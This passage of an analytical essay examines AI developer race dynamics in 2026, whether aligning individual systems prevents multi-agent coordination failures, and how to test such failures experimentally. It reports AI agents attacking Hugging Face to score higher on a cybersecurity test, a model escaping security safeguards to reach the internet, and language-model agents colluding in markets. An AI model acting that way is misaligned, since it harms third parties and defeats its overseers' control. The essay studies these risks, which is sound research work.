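From outside, all these situations look the same, because everyone rushes. They differ in what would make a developer slow down:

| Why developers rush | What should slow a developer down |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | A binding rule or a penalty |
| Stag hunt with too little trust | Good evidence that rivals are being careful |
| Misjudged danger | Good evidence of the danger, even if rivals carry on |
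| A real preference for speed | Only a change in what speed brings |

Racing can also lead developers to hide the evidence that would settle the question. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race promotes secrecy, and that it also leaves less time for safety research and makes cooperation between the United States and China harder.

### The record of 2026

Developers changed their policies, paused training and called for a slower pace several times in 2026, and each of these events has more than one plausible explanation.

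Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February it dropped this promise for cases where it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change closely matches the race model with public capabilities, where the leader's caution grows with its lead. But a developer that distrusted its rivals in a stag hunt might also have made this change.

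A company might also race because it believes its own success makes the industry safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls this a "Race to the Top". He says that, at his request, recruits who choose Anthropic for its responsible practices tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then become more interested in such practices. He thinks this works best for a company in the lead. On that view, falling behind would harm safety as well as profit. An outsider can't easily distinguish this motive from a desire for revenue.

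In July, employees of AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support work on the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatures. Fortune (2026) noted that the employees did not ask any company to slow down at that point.

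Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, but the letter doesn't settle whether it is one. Developers in a stag hunt would also feel pressure not to slow down alone when trust is low. The signatories also don't set company policy, and they may fear AI more, or value market share less, than the people who do.

In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this forced the company to pause its model training. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI paused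 training again in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access.

An incident can change the payoffs so that a developer does better by pausing, even alone. In the prisoner's dilemma above, rushing gains a developer 1 point. Once the developer expects rushing to lose it more than 1 point through lawsuits, stolen models or damaged systems, care is the better choice whatever its rivals do. Ordinary self-protection could therefore explain these pauses, so they are weak evidence of whether the companies trusted one another. They do show that competitive pressure has limits. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports OpenAI's statement that its September pause came at a competitive cost.

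In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed to letting in the evaluators without waiting for others.

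Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories took nine hours to endorse a slower pace. Altman also promised to admit evaluators. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* that Altman suggested in an interview with Fortune that a coordinated plan might come soon.

This looks like a stag hunt in which the parties are trying to build trust, and letting evaluators in is more convincing than making an announcement. But the evaluators check whether a company follows its stated safety practices, and a company could follow all of them while developing AI as fast as it can. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could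 hold back new abilities from release.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). If he is right, companies already have enough reason to be careful on their own, though a company that didn't want to be slowed down could make the same argument.

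The appeals also had commercial uses. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a stock-market listing. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes readings of the essay that range from marketing for the listing to a sincere warning that doesn't go far enough. He also reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

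The game between states may therefore differ from the game between companies. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to limit its AI industry by treaty, and that China can't accept inspections of confidential models and training processes. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Even if American developers fully trusted one another, they might still keep up their pace to stay ahead of China.

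On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes it as four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. In his model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each laboratory gains as much as before from going faster. Even requiring every laboratory to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety would lower the chance of catastrophe in the model only from 75 to about 54 per cent. Signing required little of the companies, so they could have done it to build trust, to please the government or to head off a stricter law. The audits could still help if the race is a stag hunt and rivals learn the results.

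The companies have continued to launch products since October. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* lists a cheaper Claude model, a new ChatGPT interface and a workplace agent from Google, all launched within about a week. This is weak evidence that the companies were ignoring their own appeals, because those appeals concerned how fast the most capable models improve, and a cheaper model doesn't make the most capable ones better.

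On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay is therefore the clearest recorded case of voluntary restraint, and the hardest to explain as a prisoner's dilemma in which a developer always does better by rushing.

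But the delay may have set research back only a little. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and would make up for part of the lost time. Anthropic may also have thought its lead was large enough to meet its condition from February. Security is another possible reason for the delay, since Anthropic was moving sensitive models to isolated computers to make them harder to steal.

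A longer Chinese version of the article, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, gives less flattering explanations for the proposal. Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that a slowdown would help the laboratories financially because each more capable model costs more to build. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 16 per cent on the day of the announcement. A broker recommended the shares and they joined a major index on the same day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the slowdown.

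A joint slowdown that saves all the companies money could be collusion as well as a safety measure. Competition law may treat it as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. If developers are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to slow down as long as the others do, the law could prevent an agreement they might otherwise reach by talking.

A few hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. It argued that common standards would let developers be cautious without losing ground to rivals, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). One metric it proposed is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes their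 results hard to compare. Until they agree on a method, each laboratory's figure will give its rivals little assurance.

### Why nobody can run the experiment

An experiment to identify which game AI developers are playing would need many separate AI industries. Researchers would give developers in a random half of them a reliable way to check how careful their rivals are, then see whether those industries slowed down. But there is only one industry, with a handful of leading developers, and an incident at one immediately affects the others. Letting a comparison group race unchecked would also be dangerous. Asking developers doesn't resolve the question, because a developer that plans to rush would also want its rivals to believe it will be careful.

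Comparing cases can provide a little evidence about how competition affects developers. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the release of its first Claude model by about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. By 2026, Anthropic no longer promised to pause if it lacked a significant lead. Stronger competition could explain the change, but so could the customers and large investors Anthropic had acquired by then.

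Researchers may be able to make a more informative comparison as outside evaluators start work at different companies at different times. If a company slows down after its rivals' evaluators report good conduct, that is evidence for a stag hunt. If good reports change nothing, a prisoner's dilemma or a real preference for speed becomes more likely. Researchers would have to record these predictions in advance, because either result is easy to explain afterwards.

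*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a scheme that would produce similar evidence. A developer whose model fails tests for dangerous capabilities would pause some of its work, and the other developers, once told, would pause related work. Each failed test would then show whether rivals also pause.

Games with human players allow proper experiments. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on the opponent's last move and on who was ahead, and players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. This resembles the race model with private capabilities, in which weak teams take the most risk. But the experimenters chose the payoffs, so the result shows how people behave in a race, not whether developers are in one. The players also didn't answer to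 boards, investors or governments.

War games can come closer to real decisions by having former officials or executives play states and companies in an unfolding crisis. Organisers can run the same crisis with and without inspections, but rarely often enough for statistical analysis, and players may take risks they would avoid if the losses were real. The main advantage of war games is that players can do things no payoff table includes. For example, a player whose company is falling behind might ask the government to restrain the leading company.

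## Whether aligning each system would be enough

Much of the danger in a race comes from developers releasing systems that don't do what their owners want. Suppose developers learned to align every system cheaply. People who call multipolar coordination failure a separate route to catastrophe believe that a serious danger would remain. Their argument has four premises:

1. No single system or actor gains decisive control first.
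2. Individual systems are aligned well enough for the interactions between them to matter.
3. Capable AI does not solve coordination problems by itself.
4. Some of the resulting failures are large and irreversible.

A researcher who proposed large experiments with populations of AI agents in 2024 gave the first three premises as conditions for such work to make a difference. The researcher estimated a 65 per cent probability that there is reason to expect the third. This is a personal judgment, and it isn't the chance of a catastrophe, which requires all four premises to hold. If the third premise had a 65 per cent chance of holding and the first two had an even chance each, the combined chance would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.65, or about 16 per cent, before considering whether the damage would be permanent.

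### If one system pulls ahead

Most often, people who dismiss the argument expect a fast takeoff, in which one system passes some threshold of ability and then improves itself so quickly that it outclasses all the others combined. Only that system's goals would then matter, and it would have no comparable system to coordinate with.

In 2026, the leading developers didn't act as if one of them was about to pull far ahead. Anthropic stopped promising to pause when it lacks a significant lead, and OpenAI wanted common standards so that a cautious developer wouldn't fall behind. A company with no serious rivals would have had little reason to do either, although companies may exaggerate the competition to excuse their own speed.

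However, a small gap between developers today is only weak evidence against a fast takeoff. Suppose AI's ability to do research doubles every four months and one developer is two months behind another. The leader's AI is then about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If AI takes over the research and the doubling time falls to a week, the same two months contain almost nine doublings, and the leader's AI is about 400 times as capable. The follower could still catch up if it copied or stole the leader's methods, or if the leader stopped to test.

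A large lead in research would also not by itself give a company control of the world. In the exchange beneath Critch's Production Web story, Shulman pointed out that the United States produced over $20 trillion a year and China over $14 trillion, out of more than $130 trillion worldwide. Both states have legal and physical power over the companies on their territory, so a company with a runaway system would have to win over or defeat its own government before it could rule anyone else. Critch guessed that the chance of a unipolar takeover this century was at most 3 per cent, well below his figure for a gradual loss of control by several cultures.

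Even a world that ends up with one dominant system may go through a multipolar period first. Competition in that period could determine which system wins and how carefully its developer builds it. Someone would have to be nearly certain that one system will take off early and fast to ignore coordination problems altogether.

### What intent alignment would remove

Without assuming a takeoff, Shulman and Christiano argued that intent alignment would remove most of the risk even if many powerful systems existed side by side. Shulman thought it would be enough for systems to try to help their owners and not lie to them or kill them. Within a country, officials advised by such systems would notice if a company or its products threatened to overthrow the state, and would have help stopping them. Between countries, he relied on a few well-advised governments agreeing to a slowdown. He noted that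 the major powers have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction.

He had two reservations. AI might let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers' AI or weapons before the superpowers could stop them. The United States and China might also wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

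Critch answered partly by treating alignment as a matter of degree. He warned against treating a number very close to 1 as 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. By the same arithmetic, a system that keeps 99.99 per cent of what its owner wants at each decision would have lost practically all of it after a million decisions. But the losses build up this far only if nobody corrects them. If the owner restores the system to its original state after every thousand decisions, it never falls below about 90 per cent.

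Much therefore depends on how hard the corrections are, which another participant in the exchange suspected was the real disagreement. If a small team can check and correct a system in a couple of days, the system is only slightly misaligned, and competition stops the owner from checking. The system is misaligned in the ordinary sense if checking it takes a large part of the effort that went into training it, and the remedy is then alignment research. Critch conceded that companies would be less tempted to skip their checks if alignment were easier.

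Critch also argued that companies will pay for alignment research anyway, because they have commercial reasons to make their systems do what they want. He expected them to release a system once it was reliable enough to give its owner an advantage, which is a lower standard than being safe in a world full of such systems. He therefore thought a new researcher could do more good by working on cooperation. Christiano was sceptical of most of the work Critch had in mind, and replied that the companies in Critch's own story try to align their systems and fail. This part of the dispute concerns where extra effort helps most, so a person could agree with Critch about it and still believe, as Shulman did, that solving alignment would remove most of the danger.

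Whether alignment would be enough also depends on how alignment is defined. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns that if every harmful outcome counts as evidence of misalignment, the term can explain any failure and nobody can test it. It would then be true only by definition that aligned systems never cause a catastrophe. He wants the standard set in advance, much as courts judge negligence by what someone could have known at the time.

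When the board tells Critch's automated chief executive to stop holding meetings, even a standard fixed in advance wouldn't settle whether the system is aligned, because the standard could be either the board's instruction or what the board wants in the long run.

### Whether capable AI would coordinate by itself

AI agents might be much better than people at reaching agreements. They could work through thousands of possible contracts far faster than human negotiators, inspect one another's code, and take disputes to a mediator that both sides had examined. One participant in the exchange with Critch argued that people with aligned but uncooperative systems could ask those systems to design cooperative ones. An uncooperative system would also have a reason to change itself if it estimated even a small chance that others would do the same.

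The prisoner's dilemma used earlier shows why. Suppose agent A rewrites itself to be careful with any agent that has made the same change, and to rush otherwise. If B has changed too, A gets 3 instead of 1. If B hasn't, A rushes as before and loses nothing. So as long as A can tell whether B has changed, any chance that it has makes the rewrite worthwhile.

If A can be fooled, it may get 0 instead of 1 by being careful with an agent that only pretends to have changed. Suppose the chance that B has really changed is 5 per cent, and a fraction *f* of unchanged agents pass A's inspection. The rewrite gains A

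0.05 × 2 − 0.95 × *f*

on average, which is positive only if *f* is below about 10.5 per cent. The hope that agents will make themselves cooperative therefore rests on inspections that catch about nine fakes in ten, against agents with a strong motive to pass.

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) doubt that AI systems will become cooperative simply by becoming more capable. Developers mostly train and test AI on fixed text, fixed measures of what people like and fixed benchmarks, none of which react to the system. After release, people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to it. The patterns it learned to exploit then disappear, and they disappear faster the harder it exploits them.

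Agents that each try to serve their own user can still leave every user worse off. Suppose a thousand drivers normally take a main road, which always takes 30 minutes. A back road takes 20 minutes when empty and one minute more for every 50 cars. An agent that has learned from past traffic sends its driver down the back road and saves 10 minutes. If all thousand drivers use such an agent, they all take the back road and the trip takes 40 minutes.

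More capable agents would foresee the jam and spread out until 500 cars used the back road, which would then take 30 minutes, the same as the main road. Nobody would be late, but the back road would save no one any time. With only 250 cars, the back road would take 25 minutes, and by taking turns every driver could save 5 minutes one day in four. But a driver who broke the rota would save nearly 5 minutes on the other days as well.

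Better prediction therefore removes the jam but not the temptation. To get the remaining benefit, the agents would need to agree on a rota and enforce it, which a thousand programs might manage more easily than a thousand people. Trivedi and colleagues argue persuasively that skill at fixed tasks won't automatically give agents this ability. But they are criticizing a training method, and their criticism applies less if developers train agents among others that adapt to them. Großmann quotes a similar view from Anthropic, which wrote in January 2026 that neither stronger intelligence nor individual alignment naturally produces coordination. That is a developer's judgment about the systems it had seen by then, so it is weaker evidence about much more capable ones.

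Torges doubts that intelligence alone lets agents agree on what is fair. He adds that training may fix an agent's assumptions, or its attachment to one rule of fair division, before the agent can question them. He therefore thinks developers should settle what counts as fair in advance, and that their ignorance would help them do so.

In the earlier example of 100 plots of land, one bargaining rule split the plots equally and the other split them about 67 to 33. An agent that knows which side it is on has a reason to hold out for the rule that gives it more land. A developer that thinks its future systems are equally likely to be on either side expects an average of 50 plots under either rule, so it gains nothing by holding out and could lose a great deal if the systems later go to war. Torges expects people's fear of large losses to help developers agree too. They could train their systems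 in compatible ways or build a single joint system, which would remove the need for bargaining between systems.

Real developers may know more about their prospects than this, and the leader in a race may expect to be on the stronger side. Shulman doubted that technical work on groups of learning agents was especially helpful, because aligned systems could do it themselves once they were smart enough. He thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, between people while they were still developing AI. He and Torges disagree about what later systems can repair, but both think that what developers agree on beforehand is very important.

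Collusion provides some evidence that agents can coordinate without help. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents which pass every individual test of alignment can drift into harmful behaviour as a group. It cites market experiments in which language-model agents divided up products or reduced competition without being told to. Agents that collude in this way harm their customers, but they also escape a prisoner's dilemma among themselves. The same ability might help agents avoid more dangerous conflicts, at least where they meet repeatedly and can see what the others do.

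### Whether the damage would be permanent

Most coordination failures in history have been damaging but recoverable. Fishing fleets have depleted fish stocks, depositors have brought down banks, and states have fought world wars. The survivors have usually rebuilt, and sometimes they have written rules to prevent a repeat. Many of the dangers described for AI agents are faster or larger versions of these problems, which makes the dangers more believable and the record of recovery more relevant.

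Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for a failure without recovery. Another participant in the exchange with Critch took some comfort from the large number of nuclear near misses, reasoning that something must be pushing states strongly away from the worst outcome if so many crises have ended without a nuclear war. This inference is weaker than it looks, because even if each crisis carried a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war, 20 crises would pass without one 36 per cent of the time. And if such a war killed everyone, nobody would be left to study the record, so any record that people can study contains no such war.

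Past recoveries also depended on time and on help from places the failure hadn't reached, and AI could reduce both. Trivedi and colleagues note that developers can change an AI system's behaviour within days, while laws, skills and customs take weeks to years to adapt. They also warn that habits and dependence on shared infrastructure can lock a society into a bad arrangement.

Many of the failures people expect from AI agents would be easy to reverse, however. Großmann gives the example of public bodies that can handle comments and applications only because writing them takes effort. If AI makes writing them almost effortless, every applicant's agent may serve its user faithfully while the office receives more than it can process. The office could respond by charging a fee or limiting submissions. There would be no similar chance to recover from an automated war, or from the Production Web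 once it had used up the oxygen. The case for irreversible harm therefore rests on a few extreme scenarios, and we can learn little about their likelihood from how often everyday failures occur.

### Separate cause or amplifier

Coordination failures could also lead to catastrophe by making other dangers worse. Suppose that a race between developers raises the chance of a catastrophe caused by a misaligned system from 10 to 20 per cent, and that conflict between aligned systems adds another 2 percentage points, for a total of 22. Solving alignment would remove 20 of these points, and solving coordination would remove 12 (the 10 added by the race and the 2 from conflict).

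The two figures add up to 32, more than the whole risk, because 10 of the points require both a race and a misaligned system, so solving either problem removes them. Each side can therefore truthfully say that its problem accounts for more than half of the danger. In this example, only 2 points come from a strictly separate route. The numbers are invented, but Shulman accepted the general pattern. He thought competitive pressure was the main reason anyone would give a poorly aligned system enough freedom to cause a catastrophe.

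Expert opinion gives some indication of how large the two parts are. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' ratings and reasons. For each risk in their own field, the experts estimated how likely different levels of harm were by 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or human rights.

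"Multi-agent risks" were one of the 24 categories, and 109 of the experts claimed expertise in them. On average, the panel put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent or more for every category, even if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. Multi-agent risks were not among the five categories with the highest expected severity, nor among the five that experts most often named as a top concern.

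"Competitive dynamics", meaning a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, did rank among the five most severe risks. The experts put its chance of causing a catastrophe at 16.6 per cent if current practices continued and 7 per cent with precautions. The panel rated this race as more severe than the interactions between systems. This fits the view that coordination failures are mainly an amplifier, although the experts who rated the two categories were not all the same.

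Some written comments support the same view. One expert called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk of their own, and thought that transparency and controls on individual systems could deal with much of the problem. Another feared that people would lose track of millions of interacting agents while depending on them too heavily to switch them off. A third worried less about a sudden takeoff by the first very capable system than about many systems coordinating too well, and faster than people could step in.

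The comments differ so much partly because the category is so broad. It includes conflict and collusion, failures that spread through a network, security weaknesses and a lack of trust, so its rating isn't a rating of multipolar coordination failures. Experts also had to score each risk separately and could not say how much of one risk worked through another. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants are not proven forecasters and may worry more about AI than other experts do. The ratings also don't show whether the harm would be permanent. A loss of $100 billion would count as catastrophic, but is less than 0.1 per cent of the world output that Shulman cited.

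Großmann defends the idea of a separate cause on more general grounds. He argues that alignment "does not compose", meaning that a guarantee about each agent doesn't carry over to the group, and a guarantee about the group doesn't carry over once the group deals with people and institutions that adapt to it. The prisoner's dilemma shows he is right about guarantees, since two perfectly faithful agents can both end up worse off. But Shulman claimed only that alignment would remove most of the risk, which could be true without a guarantee. Großmann also concedes that none of the experiments he cites established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted, so some of the failures may have come from faults in individual agents.

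### What would have to be true

Coordination failure would be a major danger in its own right only if several centres of power lasted long enough for their systems to come into serious conflict or take control away from people, and if honest advice failed to prevent this. Advice could fail if supervision slowed growth so much that no company or state dared to keep it, or if agents committed themselves to incompatible demands before they could inspect one another. The damage would also have to spread faster than people could respond, or destroy something they could not replace.

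For alignment to be nearly enough, owners would need truthful warnings while they could still change course, and checking their systems would have to keep requiring few resources. A few governments would need enough power to impose limits on everyone else, and reliable ways to verify that the others complied. Weaker groups would have to remain unable to build systems or weapons that could ruin the rest.

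The first of these worlds can arise even with good advice and sensible leaders. If supervision halves a company's growth, an honest adviser will report that the company can't adopt it alone and keep up with its rivals. In the second world, the same adviser could add that the rivals had agreed to supervision too, and show how to check that they were keeping to the agreement.

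## Turning the arguments into claims that can be measured

How much supervision slows growth and how often faithful agents harm one another's principals are empirical questions. Researchers can't observe a whole economy of automated firms, but they can put a few AI agents in an artificial market or on a shared computer and measure what happens. The results bear on the arguments only if the experiment lets researchers distinguish coordination failures from failures with other causes, such as an impossible task or agents that don't understand the rules.

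### What an experiment needs

Researchers first have to decide which outcomes count as failures. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, each agent gets 3 if both are careful and 1 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Suppose that both agents are careful in 40 of 100 runs, only one rushes in 35, and both rush in 25. The failure rate is 60 per cent if any rushing counts as a failure, and 25 per cent if only mutual rushing does. The lower figure fits the definition of a coordination failure, because only mutual rushing leaves both agents worse off than if both had been careful.

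Measuring a coordination failure also requires a benchmark of what the agents could have achieved together. Hammond and colleagues use the best possible result for agents that share a goal, and the Pareto frontier for agents whose goals partly conflict. Either benchmark has to allow for what the agents could know and do. Suppose two identical robots arrive at the same moment at two doorways, each wide enough for one. They can't communicate and nothing distinguishes them, so each picks the left doorway with the same probability. They collide least often when that probability is one half, and even then they collide half the time. A supervisor who saw both robots could prevent every collision, but the benchmark for the robots themselves should be a 50 per cent success rate.

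Comparing the agents with a single controller shows how much they lose because control is divided. Suppose one agent makes both sides' choices in the prisoner's dilemma and earns them 6 points in total, while two copies of it, one serving each side, earn a total of 2. Dividing control then appears to lower the total by 4 points. But a single controller often knows more, because it sees both sides' information. Researchers can separate the two effects by adding a version in which control is divided but the agents share everything they know.

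Finally, the groups under comparison need equal computing budgets. The group of Claude agents that beat a single copy in Anthropic's internal test also used several times as much text, so the test can't show how much of the gain came from working together. But if ten agents split the budget that one agent had, each has a tenth as much text to think with, and the group may fail for that reason alone. Researchers can also test the group with each member given the single agent's full budget. If it still fails, a shortage of computing isn't the explanation.

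Extra information can distort a comparison in the same way. Ao and colleagues, cited in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), argue that most comparisons between arrangements of agents cannot separate the effect of organisation from the effect of extra information. To try to avoid this problem, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had one model forecast 100 real events in five arrangements, with the same tools, prompt template and maximum reply length in each. The total amount of computing still varied, which they reported. Three of their five advance predictions about the kinds of error were correct. But no difference between any two arrangements was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons, so even a fairly careful design may need far more than 100 cases.

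### Whether the interaction caused the failure

A failure is due to interaction if the group does worse than the agents' separate results predict. Suppose two agents each write half of a program, and the program works only if both halves do. Working alone, agent A gets its half right 90 per cent of the time and agent B 80 per cent. If their errors are independent, the program should work 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of the time.

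Their errors may not be independent, because two copies of one model tend to find the same tasks hard. If B fails on every task that A fails on, the program should work 80 per cent of the time. If they never fail on the same task, it should work 70 per cent of the time. Based on their separate results, the pair should therefore succeed between 70 and 80 per cent of the time, whatever the pattern of errors. A success rate of 71 per cent is no evidence of trouble between the agents. If the rate is only 45 per cent, at least 25 points of the loss come from something that happens only when they work together. The agents may, for example, have assumed different formats for the same data.

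This calculation doesn't work in a prisoner's dilemma, where an agent's result depends on what another agent chooses. Researchers can instead pair each agent with two scripted partners, one that is always careful and one that always rushes, and check that it makes the best reply to each. In a single round, a faithful and competent agent should rush against both. If two agents pass this check and then earn less together than a single controller would have earned playing both sides, repairing either agent wouldn't help, and the result meets the definition of a multipolar coordination failure.

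The experiments Großmann cites lack such a check. Without it, a critic can always blame a flaw in one of the agents, as Christiano did with Critch's automated chief executive.

### Whether it matters which agents take part

Critch also claims that processes like his Production Web continue regardless of which agents carry them out. A process is agent-agnostic if the outcome changes little when the agents are replaced under the same incentives, but changes a lot when the incentives change. To test this, researchers need at least two kinds of agent and two sets of incentives.

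Suppose copies of model X play the prisoner's dilemma against each other, and copies of model Y do the same. Each pair plays 100 single rounds with the usual payoffs and 100 in which an agent that rushes also loses 2 points, so taking care is the better choice whatever the other agent does. The table shows how often both agents rush. All the numbers are invented.

| | Usual payoffs | Rushing costs 2 points |
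|---|---|---|
| **Model X** | 80 | 12 |
| **Model Y** | 76 | 10 |

Changing the incentives by adding the penalty lowers the failure rate by 68 percentage points for model X and 66 for model Y. Switching models changes the rate by only 4 points under the usual payoffs and 2 with the penalty. Critch's claim predicts this larger effect from incentives, which would suggest changing them before trying to improve either model.

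The same experiment could produce other patterns, again with invented numbers:

| What changes the outcome | X, usual payoffs | Y, usual payoffs | X, penalty | Y, penalty | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model | 80 | 12 | 78 | 10 | Something is wrong with X, and replacing it would help |
| The model and the incentives in combination | 80 | 12 | 10 | 8 | X gives in to a temptation that Y resists, so either change would help |
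| Neither | 80 | 78 | 79 | 77 | The agents misunderstand the game, or the penalty doesn't reach them |

It takes many runs to show that the choice of model makes little difference. With 100 runs in each cell, the observed gap of 4 points in Y's favour is compatible with a true gap anywhere from about 8 points in X's favour to about 16 in Y's. To measure the gap to within 5 points either way, researchers would need roughly 530 runs per cell. They should also say beforehand how small a gap counts as "little", since failing to find a difference does not show that there is none.

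In this game, rushing gains an agent 1 point, so a penalty of half a point leaves rushing the better choice. A researcher who tried only that penalty might wrongly conclude that incentives have no effect. If X and Y learned from much the same text, similar results would be weak evidence about very different agents. To test whether the process is also robust, researchers would have to replace one agent mid-run and see whether the others restore the process.

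Pierucci and colleagues used a similar method, varying features of the setting, to study agents that browsed a feed of 48 news items in random order and chose which to endorse. The agents chose almost entirely from the first few items. They were more likely to choose an item if they saw that others had liked it, but only if it was near the top, and additional likes made no difference. Position in the feed therefore explained most of the herding. The experiment varied the feed but not the agents, so it is only half of the test for an agent-agnostic process.

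### Incompetence and bad incentives

Agents that don't understand the game can also produce what looks like a social dilemma. If two agents ignore the payoffs and choose at random whether to rush, both will rush in about a quarter of rounds, and at least one will rush in about three quarters. An observer who saw only these figures might conclude that the agents had rushed for individual gain.

Hammond and colleagues separate failures that arise because agents competently pursue their objectives from those caused by incompetence or vulnerability. This distinction matters for predictions about more capable systems, because better models should remove failures of understanding but not bad incentives. An experiment with a weak model can therefore exaggerate the danger if the agents all rush by mistake. It can also understate the danger if they are careful only because they haven't noticed that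 they could gain by rushing.

Researchers can check for incompetence in several ways. They can ask each agent how many points every combination of choices would earn, and exclude agents that answer incorrectly. They can add a game in which care is always the better choice, as it is with the 2-point penalty. Agents that choose at random will both rush in a quarter of those rounds too, whereas agents that respond to incentives will stop rushing. Researchers can also compare models. Better understanding may be a remedy if the models that understand the payoffs best rush least, but if those models rush most, the incentives are the more likely cause.

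An agent can score well on these checks without being faithful, because it may understand the payoffs perfectly and still pursue something its principal doesn't want. Researchers therefore need to check alignment and competence separately, as Sourbut and colleagues do in their measures of delegation.

### Whether a failure can happen and how often it will

Some experiments are designed to show that a failure is possible, meaning that agents can produce it in at least one set-up. Others estimate its propensity, meaning how often it occurs in conditions similar to actual use. A high failure rate in an experiment can be strong evidence that the failure is possible while giving almost no evidence of its propensity.

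Hammond and colleagues' driving experiment is a clear example. They fine-tuned two versions of GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old, training each one further on a small set of examples. One version learned the American rule of moving to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned the Indian rule of moving to the left. In each simulation, the two versions drove on a two-lane road with an ambulance approaching from behind. A separate model described the scene to them in words, and each then chose an action, such as changing lanes or keeping its speed. Hammond and colleagues counted a failure when the two actions conflicted and blocked the ambulance.

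The fine-tuned pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5 per cent), while ordinary versions of GPT-3.5 failed in 2 of 40 (5 per cent). Chance can't plausibly explain so large a gap. The result shows that a shared goal is not enough for coordination, since both drivers were meant to let the ambulance through and neither rule is faulty by itself.

The conflict between the rules may not have caused all the additional failures. The fine-tuned models had learned opposite rules, but they had also received extra training on narrow material, which can make a model worse at other things. Testing two models trained on the *same* rule would separate these explanations, but Hammond and colleagues report no such test. If such a pair also blocked the ambulance in about 2 of 40 simulations, the conflict would account for nearly all the additional failures. If it did so in 20 of 40, the extra training would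 account for many of them.

They also trained the clash into the models on purpose, so the 77.5 per cent doesn't measure how often drivers with opposite rules will meet. If such drivers met in one encounter in 1,000, the clash would block an ambulance about 0.8 times in every 1,000 encounters, whereas the ordinary models' failure rate of 5 per cent would block one 50 times. Companies that sell self-driving cars in India have good reason to teach them Indian rules, so cars on the same road should seldom disagree. The risk may be greater with conventions that no law settles, such as how a negotiating agent signals its final offer, because developers could easily choose different ones without noticing.

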